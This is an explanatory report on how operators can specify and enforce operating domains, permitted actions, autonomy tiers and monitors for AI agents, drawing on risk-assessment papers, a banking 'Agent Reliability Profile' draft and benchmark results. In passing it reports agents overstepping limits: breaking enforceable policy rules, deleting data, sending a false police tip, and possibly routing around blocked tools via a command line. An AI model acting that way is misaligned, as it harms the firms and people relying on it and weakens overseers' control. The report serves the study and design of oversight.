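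A stricter deadline would have done little to speed up notification in Philadelphia. If Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 72 of the 81 days passed before it knew about the tip, and a deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the last nine. The police had the message from the first night, but its text didn't identify the sender as an AI agent or give them anyone to call.

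## Khlaaf's proposal for an operating domain for general AI models

An operator can start by stating the conditions in which an agent should work, instead of listing what it must not do. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued early and explicitly for doing this with general AI models. Her paper *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* first appeared in March 2023, when she worked at the security company Trail of Bits, and reappeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2026. Trail of Bits' *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023) announced the aim of extending the operational design domain (ODD) beyond vehicles to all AI-based systems.

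### Why assess each application separately

Khlaaf argues that assessors cannot judge a system's safety without knowing its conditions of use. A driving system that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in a storm. An operational design domain (ODD) states those conditions, so assessors know which hazards to look for. General models come with no such statement, and they have so many possible applications that assessing their risk as a whole is intractable. Khlaaf concludes that assessors should assess the risk of each intended use separately.

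Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and they have no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle for every domain. Khlaaf therefore considers it unproductive to insist that evaluators first test a general model on every conceivable task.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, partly agree. When a system has a specific function, engineers can work out its hazards from that function and its surroundings, but for a general model they would have to consider every function and every setting. However, Bloomfield and Rushby add that a general model needs stronger assurance than any one of its applications because it supports many of them. If a flaw in the model appears in all its applications, separate assessors might each dismiss it as rare. Aviation regulators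 avoid this problem by certifying engines as well as the aircraft that use them, and AI assessors could likewise examine both the model and the application.

In *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, submitted to a US government agency, Khlaaf argues that regulation should mostly follow each sector's existing practices because a claim about an AI system may be true only within a stated scope. Khlaaf also considers the full process used in safety-critical industries too rigorous for less critical applications.

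### Five categories for a small firm's agent

Khlaaf's version of the ODD has five categories. Suppose a ten-person building firm lets a general-purpose agent manage its email and shared files. An assessor might fill in the categories like this:

| Category | What it covers | The firm's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as law, health or finance | Office productivity, and finance if it handles invoices |
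| Users and agents | People who use, own or oversee the system, or appear in its data | The office manager, staff, customers, and the owner, who approves some messages |
| Vector | The part of the system a hazard comes through, such as its data, model or interface | Incoming email and the connections to the mail and file services |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, race, disability and health status | Health status, in employees' sick notes |
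| Assets | What the organisation could lose, such as data, money or equipment | Contracts, customer records and money |

The assessor then works through combinations of these categories, looking for hazards and the events that could trigger them. Each hazard gets a severity from 1 (catastrophic, such as a death) to 4 (minor) and a frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable), which together form the hazard risk index. In one of Khlaaf's examples, developers train a skin-cancer classifier on too few images of some groups, and it misses cancers on non-white skin. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable.

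Engineers use the index to decide which hazards to address first. After adding safeguards, they rate the hazards again, and they repeat the process until no undesirable risk remains. For the building firm, with invented ratings, part of the result might be:

| Hazard | Trigger | Rating | Safeguard | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the only copy of a contract | A request to "clear out old files" | 3C | Deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days | 4C |
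| The agent sends a sick note to a customer | A request to forward "the latest note" | 3D | A person approves every attachment | 3E |
| The agent enters a fraudster's bank details in the supplier list | An email that appears to come from a supplier | 2C | The office manager phones the supplier before any change | 2D |

An assessor considering the risks of sorting email might easily forget about health data, but the fourth category requires them to look for it. The two parts of the rating also show how each safeguard works. Keeping deleted files for 30 days makes a mistaken deletion less harmful but no less frequent, while requiring approval for attachments makes wrong disclosures less frequent.

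Khlaaf wants legislators and regulators to help set the threshold for acceptable risk, which the index does not determine. A business may set its own threshold for low-harm uses that need no further regulation.

### The missing likelihoods

The letters in the firm's table are guesses, and the firm has no good way to improve them. Suppose the agent tidies folders 1,000 times a year. The firm will lose an important file about once a year if the agent destroys one in every 1,000 attempts, but only about once a century if the rate is one in 100,000. As with Waymo's four-hour test around school buses, a short trial could not distinguish these rates.

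*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard. Engineers can measure how often a hardware component fails at random, but software failures come from faults in the design. With machine learning, developers design how a model learns but not what it learns, so they can't infer its behaviour from the design. Khlaaf writes that estimating likelihood will require new methods from fields ranging from machine learning to social science. Frequency is half of the risk index, so without such methods the order in which engineers tackle hazards depends heavily on opinion.

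AI companies have had the same difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one company that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a risk score between 1 and 64. The company gives an example in which safeguards reduce the score from 49 to 5, but it doesn't explain how it arrived at these numbers or why 5 is acceptable.

The firm can still act on severity alone. Keeping deleted files for 30 days is worthwhile at either of the rates above, because it costs little and losing a contract could be expensive. Likelihood matters more when a safeguard takes up people's time, as approving every attachment does.

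### Tasks that nobody listed

The main objection to assessing each use separately is that people want a general-purpose agent precisely for tasks nobody has listed. Suppose the building firm's office manager asks the agent to deal with a letter from the landlord's lawyer. The firm has assessed the agent for office work and invoices, but not for legal work. Under Khlaaf's approach, the firm would need another assessment first, which would take longer than it would take the manager to answer the letter.

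Khlaaf's remark that assessing every conceivable task first is unproductive only partly answers this. It is a good reason for evaluators to begin with particular uses, but the firm still needs to know what the agent should do with an unlisted request in the meantime.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) offers a fuller answer, based on how institutions delegate authority. An employer sets rules for what an employee may do alone instead of approving each action in advance. Similarly, an agent has a "delegation envelope" of permitted actions, which must meet conditions about the meaning of the request, the evidence, the procedure and the institution's rules. The agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and outside it either refers the matter to someone else or does nothing. If the rules let the agent draft any letter but send only routine replies to customers, it could draft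 an answer to the lawyer and leave the manager to send it.

An agent often can't be certain that an action meets the conditions, so the proposal also has a version based on probability. The agent may take action a only if

P(a meets all the conditions) ≥ α(R(a))

Here R(a) is the severity of the action, and the required probability α never falls as severity rises. The firm might require 90% for saving a draft and 99.9% for sending a legal reply. The rule is sensible in principle, but someone has to estimate the probability, and a model that is confidently wrong about what it may do would pass the test.

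### Leaving the domain during a task

A driving system compares the conditions around it with its ODD while it drives. Khlaaf's proposal has no equivalent check for AI models. Khlaaf notes that ODDs should serve a system throughout its life cycle but covers only their use in risk assessment. The building firm's completed tables therefore can't stop the agent from answering the lawyer.

The proposal also predates the wide use of agents. Its categories describe where people use a model and whom it might affect, but none lists what the system may do. It mentions tools only as assets that the organisation should protect. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) fills this gap with an "operational envelope" that includes the actions an agent may take.

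Any list made before deployment can go out of date. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that a certificate for one configuration may become invalid when someone adds tools or changes the model. An agent with memory can also change its behaviour without a new software version, so nothing prompts a new test. If the building firm assesses its agent in January and connects it to the accounting software in March, the January assessment no longer describes the deployment.

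Later proposals add the missing check. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues for a design more than it tests one. A separate monitor estimates the state of the world and checks it against the ODD. If the agent leaves the ODD, the system moves to a minimal risk condition, which may mean restricting the agent's plan or handing over to a person. The ODD can include both physical limits and institutional rules, such as a ban on a robot using a hospital corridor at certain hours. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), by contrast, the agent itself must recognise that it is outside its assessed domain.

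*OffTopicEval* measured how well models from 2024 and 2025 could do this in an easy case. Agents with a narrow role, such as scheduling medical appointments, received exam questions on unrelated subjects.

| Model | Unrelated questions refused | Relevant questions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 69.7% | 99.6% |
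| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 25.5% | 99.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.9% | 99.9% |

The best of these models could already tell that a mathematics question did not belong in a scheduling service. A lawyer's letter in a building firm's inbox is harder to recognise as outside the domain, because it arrives like ordinary business mail and may concern the same people. An agent can also leave its domain by taking an action, such as opening the wrong folder, even when the request is ordinary.

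Reminding a model of its role after each question had mixed results. Llama-3.3's refusal rate for unrelated questions rose from 69.7% to 98.4%, and it still accepted 98.3% of relevant ones. But for Gemma-3 (27B), the acceptance rate for relevant questions fell from 73.7% to 37.1%.

### Small domains with their own guards

Bloomfield and Rushby would rely less on the model's judgment. They argue that engineers need to understand critical components almost completely, which they can't do with machine learning. They prefer to add a guard, a simpler component that checks what the AI does and can override it. For example, a conventional navigation system can check whether an AI-controlled drone is still inside its permitted airspace, and a conventional guidance system can take over if the drone has left it.

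A single guard can be too crude for a varied task. A car whose only guard is an emergency brake may brake too late in some situations and needlessly in others. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest dividing the operating domain into "micro-ODDs", each small enough for engineers to build a guard they can trust. The guard for traffic might combine forward-looking radar with emergency braking, while the guard for highways might use cameras to look further ahead and slow the car. A detector recognises the current micro-ODD and switches to the matching guard.

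Engineers must also be able to trust the detector, because a wrong choice would activate the wrong guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task may be simple enough for conventional software, but they present the design as an idea and report no test of it.

Although they describe micro-ODDs for vehicles, the building firm could divide its agent's work in a similar way:

- **Filing.** The agent may move files between project folders, and the guard blocks deletion.
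- **Customer replies.** The agent may write to addresses already in the conversation, and the guard blocks attachments.
- **Everything else.** The agent may prepare a draft, but only a person can send it.

The harness can identify the right group from the tool, the folder and the recipient, without using a model to interpret the task. The lawyer's letter falls into the last group even though nobody foresaw it. The agent can still help with it, and the check applies each time the agent acts.

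These guards can't interpret messages, so the agent could still promise a customer the wrong price. To detect this, a guard would need to interpret the message and have access to the firm's prices. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards often need AI for this kind of interpretation, which makes them harder to trust.

### How many rules software can enforce

Hong and colleagues examined the policies of three domain-specific agents. They treated each sentence of a policy as a possible rule, discarded those that were not rules for the agent, and asked whether ordinary program code could enforce the rest, for example by checking the details of a tool call or requiring the user to confirm an action.

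| Agent | Rules | Enforceable by software |
|---|---|---|
| Airline reservations | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable rules. The overall share of rules that software could enforce depends partly on the medical agent, whose rules Hong and colleagues generated with language models because its benchmark had none. Without that agent, software could enforce 59 of 69 rules, or 86%.

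With the rules only in the prompt, the airline agent broke an enforceable rule in 52% of tasks when it ran on GPT-4o and still broke one in 20% with GPT-5. The software checks block such violations by design, and they also raised the in-car assistant's success rate from 59% to 72%. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent learns from the error message which rule it broke and can find a permitted way to finish the task.

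That explanation is less reassuring for a general-purpose agent. The airline agent can only try another of its few reservation tools, all of which have checks, while an agent with a command line may find a method that has no checks.

Software could not enforce rules about tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. Engineers can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one. For instance, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Software can't reliably decide what counts as asking, but it can block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation". A customer who writes "I want my money back" would then get no compensation.

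The 74% figure applies to agents with written rules and a limited set of tools. In Hong and colleagues' review, five of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific agents had checkable rules for the agent as a whole, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did. The building firm could write such rules for filing and customer replies, where it knows which tools the agent needs. For the lawyer's letter and other unexpected work, the firm would still depend on the person who reads the draft.

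## Agent Reliability Profiles: operating limits for one deployment at a time

A bank's risk committee, customers and regulators all want to know what each of its AI agents may do and how it is contained, and every bank answers in its own terms. In April 2026, US banking regulators left agentic AI out of their revised guidance on model risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, proposes a standard document to fill this gap. Its authors include Michael Hsu, a former acting US Comptroller of the Currency, and others from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that makes AI benchmarks.

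MLCommons had already argued that reliability claims need limits. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) says such claims require a list of the tasks an agent supports. MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026) asks the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, to develop shared ways of stating an agent's scope. Results on Princeton's public agent leaderboard support the idea. Some agents that are reliable at open-ended reasoning struggle with structured customer service, and vice versa, so a good result in one domain is weak evidence about another.

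### Why an operating domain is not enough for an agent

The draft borrows the operational design domain (ODD) from driving but makes it one of four limits. Every robotaxi does the same job, carrying passengers between two points, whereas a bank's agents can do very different jobs within one domain. For example, two agents might both deal with failed payments, but if one only reads the records and the other releases the money, the worst thing each can do is quite different.

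The draft therefore describes the scope of a deployment D as

S(D) = (T, O, A<sup>+</sup>, A<sup>−</sup>, C)

- T is the autonomy tier, which sets how much the agent does alone and who takes over when it can't continue.
- O is the ODD, including the use, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure.
- A<sup>+</sup> and A<sup>−</sup> are the classes of action that the agent may and may not take.
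- C is the control envelope, meaning the safeguards around the agent, such as approvals, restricted credentials and logs.

The bank claims only that the agent works reliably within these limits. A<sup>+</sup> and A<sup>−</sup> supply the list of actions missing from Khlaaf's categories.

The full document, the Agent Reliability Profile, is

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

Here E is the evidence and its sources, V states how long the claim holds and what ends it, and I identifies the issuer, the deployment and the method. F is a set of pass-or-fail conditions, called floors, that a good average cannot offset. If an agent completes 99% of its test tasks but fails a safety floor, the bank cannot issue the Profile.

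### Who takes over when the agent cannot continue

The draft adapts its autonomy tiers partly from SAE International's levels of driving automation. Each tier depends on what the agent does and on who or what provides the fallback.

| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but takes no action | None needed, because a person does the task | A tool drafts a summary that an analyst publishes |
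| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person, continuously | A tool drafts one email, which a manager edits and sends |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person, continuously | A loan agent gathers credit and income data and pauses before each change to a system |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when it meets a defined hazard | The person, after the agent hands over | An agent closes low-risk trading alerts and passes on unfamiliar ones |
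| T4 | Works within fixed limits without approval | The system, which enters a tested safe state as far as possible and notifies a person afterwards | A fraud system approves or declines card payments in milliseconds |
| U | Has no specified limits, actions or fallback | Undefined | An agent that nobody has profiled |

T3 and T4 resemble Levels 3 and 4 in driving, but no tier corresponds to Level 5, where the vehicle's operating domain is unlimited. An agent that may do anything gets the status U, for "unprofiled". The bank then has to set the missing limits, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

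A T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent that relies on a distracted employee, because people who supervise a competent system tend to become slow and disengaged. Under the draft, testers of T3 agents would measure how long a person takes to gain competent control and what the agent does in the meantime. That test would have shown that Cruise's robotaxi could start moving before anyone had time to answer its request.

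The safe state at T4 depends on the action. A fraud system that wrongly declines a card can usually let the customer try again. An agent that has released a large payment to the wrong account has no safe state to return to, so a bank needs to set the tier and the permitted actions together.

### Fifty-two uses and twelve classes of action

The draft gives a deliberately open-ended list of 52 candidate uses in finance, including mortgage origination, complaint handling, fraud alerts, insurance claims and software development. Each use varies with the customers, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences of failure and the jurisdiction. If each of these four factors had only three possible values, there would be 52 × 3<sup>4</sup> = 4,212 different domains. The draft therefore standardises only the format and leaves each bank to write its own domains.

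An agent should recognise when a request, resource or observation lies outside its domain, and then halt, refuse or pass the matter on. For example, an agent that writes market research should refuse to act on margin calls, which are demands for more collateral.

The list of actions, by contrast, has a fixed set of classes:

| Class | Example | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up transactions | Nothing to undo |
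| A2 Analyse | Calculate a score | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend | Suggest how to resolve a case | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case or merge code | Partly reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Make a bounded transaction | Block a card | Partly reversible |
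| A9 Move funds | Release a bank transfer | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and adds to other risks |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent or give it credentials | Extends what the agent can do |

The classes are ordered by how reversible the action is and how serious its consequences are, so a blocked card (A8) comes after a message to a customer (A7) even though it is easier to undo. The last two classes come last because they can change what this agent or another one can do next.

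Banning classes of actions covers more than listing forbidden acts. A ban on external communication would have applied to the false police tip, although nobody had thought of police forms. The harness would still have needed a way to distinguish a tip form from a search box.

Some actions are hard to classify. If an agent updates a customer's record and the record system automatically emails the customer, one bank might call this an internal write and another an external communication. Deletion, which caused PocketOS's loss, is not among the examples and could count as either a reversible internal write or an irreversible infrastructure change. According to the draft, borderline cases are likely to take up committee time, and deletion deserves to be considered first.

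### A coding agent's Profile

An appendix to the draft works through the example of a coding agent for a bank's internal software. The agent opens pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that a person reviews before merging them into the main code.

| Part of the Profile | What the bank states |
|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | T2. The agent plans and carries out coding work, and a person approves every merge and deployment |
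| Domain | Internal software of the bank's second tier, with named repositories, tests and review procedures |
| Permitted actions | Read code, run tests, draft code, and open or comment on pull requests |
| Prohibited actions | Merge, deploy, change access controls or branch protection, change the build pipeline, and access secrets such as passwords |
| Controls | Human approval of merges, a repository credential with the fewest permissions needed, and a full log |
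| Floors | No attempted catastrophic action, no tool failure that leaves an unrecoverable state, and a minimum score for recognising the domain's boundary |
| Outside the claim | Customer-facing systems, changes that affect access control or production deployment, and looser controls |
| Validity | One month, or until a material change to the model, tools or controls |

The example shows how much one short claim has to exclude. However, the Profile prohibits access to secrets, and none of its three named controls prevents that access. The agent runs tests on code it wrote, and a test can do anything its environment allows, including use a password left in a file. The draft's catalogue of 55 controls includes an isolated environment and separate credentials for testing, which would help, but the example names neither.

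This Profile also doesn't specify a minimum score for recognising the boundary, so a bank and its regulator could both accept the Profile and still disagree about whether an agent that misses one boundary in 50 has passed.

### Evidence that would falsify the claim

Suppose an employee asks the coding agent to fix a login fault, and the agent discovers that the fix would change who has access to the system. It should stop, because the claim doesn't cover such changes. If it opens a pull request anyway, it disproves the claim about its domain. A check on permissions alone would miss this violation, because the agent is allowed to open pull requests.

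This requirement also stops a bank from excusing any accident by saying that the agent was outside its limits, where the Profile's claim no longer holds. The agent has to recognise those limits and stop, so carrying on beyond them is itself a failure.

The claim to be at T2 can be false even if the agent behaves perfectly, because T2 requires a person to review its work properly. Testers therefore look at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Two hundred approvals in a month, each after five seconds and none with a change, would suggest that reviewers approve by reflex. A low rejection rate alone would be weak evidence of this, since the agent may write good code.

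Planted mistakes give clearer evidence. Testers insert harmless but incorrect proposals, block them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewer catches. Even a reviewer who catches all 20 planted mistakes could miss up to about 14% of such mistakes in the long run, at 95% confidence. The draft also warns that managers could misuse these tests to punish staff.

If reviewers approve by reflex, the draft reclassifies the deployment as T3, which solves only part of the problem. A T3 agent is supposed to ask for help when it is uncertain, but an agent built for T2 may never do so because its design assumes that a person checks everything. If the reviewer is inattentive and the agent doesn't ask for help, nobody provides the fallback, and U would describe the deployment better.

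A control can also be documented but not enforced. Suppose the bank states in its policy that the agent cannot merge code, but the agent's credential allows merging. The claim is false even if the agent has never merged anything. The bank can find and fix this fault before it causes an incident, which is an advantage over incident-driven patching.

How much of this a bank finds depends on how it produces the Profile. At Level 1, the bank compiles it from its own records and settings without running any tests, though comparing the policy with the credential would already reveal the conflict over merging. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. Each of the four limits gets its own level, and the lowest is the Profile's headline level. If an assessor has verified the controls but the bank has only asserted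 the autonomy tier, the Profile is at Level 1.

### Changes that void a Profile

A Profile ordinarily becomes void if:

- the agent starts work in a new domain
- it gains a class of action with more serious consequences
- it gains new access, for example through broader credentials
- somebody removes a critical control
- a group of agents gets new ways to delegate work
- the model or harness changes in a way that could alter tested behaviour

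The last rule requires judgement, since almost any new model could behave differently. The draft does not specify which changes require a full re-evaluation and which need only a few tests. Until somebody has evidence on this, a bank would be safer treating every new model as a new deployment.

Agents are at least easier to retest than cars. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes roughly 3,000 runs without a failure. At ten minutes each, those runs add up to 500 hours, but many copies of the agent can run at once. The tests still cover only situations that the testers thought to include.

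Voiding a Profile withdraws a claim but does not by itself stop the agent. In one of the draft's examples, the supplier of a bank's payment agent releases a new model. The bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent, and the bank's governance committee sees the change the same day. The rule would protect people that day only if the bank also linked the agent's permissions to the Profile's status, so that suspending the Profile removed the riskier permissions.

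### When staff build their own agents

Some financial companies no longer deploy agents one at a time. BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its Eliza platform. The payments company Stripe connects one agent service to more than 1,000 skills and tools, and its teams continually create and change their own agents.

The draft acknowledges that the domain of such a platform is "open by construction". Nobody lists the uses in advance, and each session receives its tools when it runs. One ordinary Profile for the whole platform would be too broad to rule anything out. Separate Profiles for each agent would miss shared faults, such as a credential template that gives every agent too much access.

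The draft's answer is a Platform Baseline Profile, which states a ceiling for every session:

- The agent cannot exceed a stated autonomy tier without passing a stated check.
- The software makes all actions outside a stated set unavailable, so the limit does not rely on a written policy.
- The session cannot reach data outside its authorised context.

The platform also keeps an unalterable record of each session's permissions. If even one session exceeds the ceiling, the claim is false for the whole platform.

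This ceiling is more a limit on permissions than an operating domain. An ODD is supposed to specify which roads a car can handle. A 25 mph speed limiter doesn't do that, though it reduces the harm the car can do on any road. The rule about data comes closest to an ODD, since it confines an agent to certain records much as a map confines a robotaxi to certain streets.

Suppose an employee builds an agent that reads loan contracts and recommends which borrowers to treat as in breach. The ceiling permits reading, analysing and recommending. But if the employee tested the agent only on contracts in English and a colleague now uses it on contracts in Portuguese, it may identify the wrong borrowers without exceeding any permission. An ordinary Profile could have limited the domain to contracts in English. The ceiling has no such limit, so it cannot be used to detect that the agent is working outside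 that domain.

Even so, unlike a domain, the ceiling applies to tasks nobody foresaw and works even if the agent misunderstands its situation. If no session can move money, no employee can build an agent that sends a payment by mistake. The ceiling resembles Waymo's restriction on freeway driving in this respect.

The draft would combine the two. Each agent on the platform would also carry an ordinary Profile with its own domain, and that Profile would become void if the platform's claim failed. The platform can generate most of a Level 1 Profile from its settings, which makes the scheme practical for thousands of agents. But the settings record tools and permissions, and are unlikely to show which contracts the employee tried. Unless someone adds that information, the domain in the automatic Profile may do little more than repeat the permissions.

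A bank would not have to require this for every experiment. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes a similar record for each deployment, with an operating context and lists of permitted, conditional and prohibited actions. A staff-built agent would need such a record once it interacts with the organisation's systems, works across teams or does something with significant consequences. The contract agent would need one by the time the colleague in another team began to use it.

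The World Economic Forum also has a rule that when one agent calls another, the second may do only what both are allowed to do. An agent that is not allowed to move funds therefore cannot get another agent to move them. The rule does not prevent every harmful combination, and the Forum warns that certified components can still break policy when they work together.

Platforms at least select tools from a controlled list, but banks with a mix of older systems may be unable to list every tool an agent can reach. The draft includes a question for readers about whether the scheme should accommodate these banks or record the missing list as a gap. Recording a gap seems better, because prohibiting an action has little effect if nobody knows which tools could perform it. Even a complete list is not always enough, because a single entry such as "command line" can cover almost any action.

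### A domain that software monitors during the task

An Agent Reliability Profile describes limits that other software has to enforce. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, the position paper that gives agents a monitored ODD, builds more of the enforcement into the design. In its example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone during rest periods.

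Before the robot sets off, one layer of software checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. A second layer compares the robot's surroundings with the ODD. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit and notifies the caregiver. A third layer controls the robot's movements, for instance by making it wait when a resident steps into the corridor.

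The argument for separate layers is that the necessary information arrives at different times. Checking the plan could not have revealed what would later be happening in Room 15, and even a check of the room could not predict exactly how a resident would move. The paper also makes the stronger claim that any adequate design must have three layers. That claim is hard to refute because the paper counts even a single program that makes all three checks in turn as three layers with hidden boundaries.

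In the paper's notation, W is the set of all situations the agent might reach, and W<sub>ODD</sub> is the part in which it may operate. The software estimates the current situation, ŵ, and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether ŵ is in W<sub>ODD</sub>. Within the domain, it also sets an autonomy envelope:

E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H)

L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is the longest the agent may continue before a checkpoint. These limits can tighten as conditions worsen. For example, the robot may proceed through a dim corridor only below a set speed. An Agent Reliability Profile is less flexible because its tier and permitted actions stay the same until the bank issues a new profile.

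This software also triggers the minimal risk condition, so the agent does not have to recognise a domain exit itself, which is an advantage given Mythos 5's record.

The paper also shows how to combine the layers' reliability:

P(safe) = p<sub>U</sub> × p<sub>O|U</sub> × p<sub>F|OU</sub>

The three factors are the probability that the plan check succeeds, the probability that the domain check succeeds given a sound plan, and the probability that movement stays safe given both. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, their product is 0.857. About one task in seven would then violate at least one guarantee, even though each layer works at least 94% of the time. A new model would require new estimates. Standard statistical methods do not fit well because each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it.

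A monitor for an agent that works only with software would need different sensors. It might check whether a database is the live copy, whether a recent backup exists and whether the company has frozen changes. Software can often look up such facts more reliably than a robot can judge a corridor. But engineers have to think of including each check, so the monitor will also miss any condition they left out when they specified the domain.

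### Deciding whether to use an agent at all

The cheapest way to avoid an agent's specification gaps may be not to build the agent. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, start with this decision. Their field, requirements engineering, studies how to specify what a system should do. Before choosing an agent, a team would complete an Agency Justification Record, which covers six points:

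- whether the steps are hard to predict
- whether the information is unstructured
- whether the task involves acting in several systems
- whether people can check progress
- whether the team can limit the harm
- whether the agent would beat a simpler method by an amount stated in advance

Arora and colleagues apply this to a tool that comments on proposed code changes. The steps are mostly predictable, the input is structured, the tool only reads from one repository and an agent would bring little benefit, so they recommend a simpler program that prompts a language model instead of an agent. They approve a system that coordinates patients' discharge from hospital, on condition that it reduces delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 cases.

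The team writes an Agentic Delegation Policy for an agent that passes. The policy covers the agent's purpose, authority, memory, coordination with people and other agents, testing and monitoring, and future changes. It assigns each action one of three tiers of authority, whereas an Agent Reliability Profile assigns one tier to the whole deployment. The discharge system may, on its own, read charts and compare medication lists. It may draft discharge instructions for a clinician but never sign a discharge order or send the instructions to a patient.

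The policy's most useful addition is a set of stop conditions. The discharge system gives up control if chart data is still missing after two hours, if another system is unavailable or if a clinician overrides it. Such conditions specify what an agent should do when its permitted tool keeps failing, as happens in PropensityBench. The draft on Profiles lists limits on steps, time and spending in its catalogue of controls, but its coding example sets none of them.

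A written stop condition still needs enforcement. Software can enforce a limit of two hours or five failed attempts, but "unresolved conflicts", another trigger in the discharge example, are harder to detect because something has to decide whether two medical records really disagree. Arora and colleagues leave the problem of turning such policies into working controls to future research.

### What has evidence behind it

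None of these three proposals includes a trial on a working agent. The position paper reports no experiments, and its probabilities are only illustrative. Arora and colleagues developed their documents with advice from two experienced practitioners and name tests on real systems as the next step. The draft on Profiles sets out five phases of work, starting with agreement on its vocabulary.

MLCommons' earlier scheme did not get far enough to test boundaries either. McGregor and colleagues planned to test whether agents stay within their tasks only after the agents had shown they could do them. In December 2025 they looked at airline booking, retail orders, telephone support and running a vending machine, and no agent clearly qualified even for the test of basic capability. Agents have improved considerably since then, so the result is only weak evidence of whether they would stay within bounds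 today.

Some parts have better support, which includes Hong and colleagues' results on fixed checks, *OffTopicEval*'s simple test of boundary recognition, and decades of research on inattentive supervisors of automated systems. None of this shows that a bank with a complete Profile will have fewer incidents than one without, and the draft lists as an open question which measurements predict real incidents.

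A Profile's limits may also miss wrong charges and refunds. Princeton reports that these remain the newest models' most frequent violations, although those models break rules much less often overall. An agent that refunds $500 instead of $50 may be in the right domain, taking a permitted action with a valid credential. The bank would need an accuracy floor or a check on the amount to catch that error.

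In the draft's first phase, which would take fairly little effort, several banks would separately classify the same example deployments and compare their answers. If they disagree about whether an automatic email counts as external communication, they will also disagree about which agents have broken their limits. In the second phase, banks would write Level 1 Profiles for real agents and record the effort. The draft allows for abandoning the scheme at that point if Profiles take too much effort or don't help anyone make decisions.
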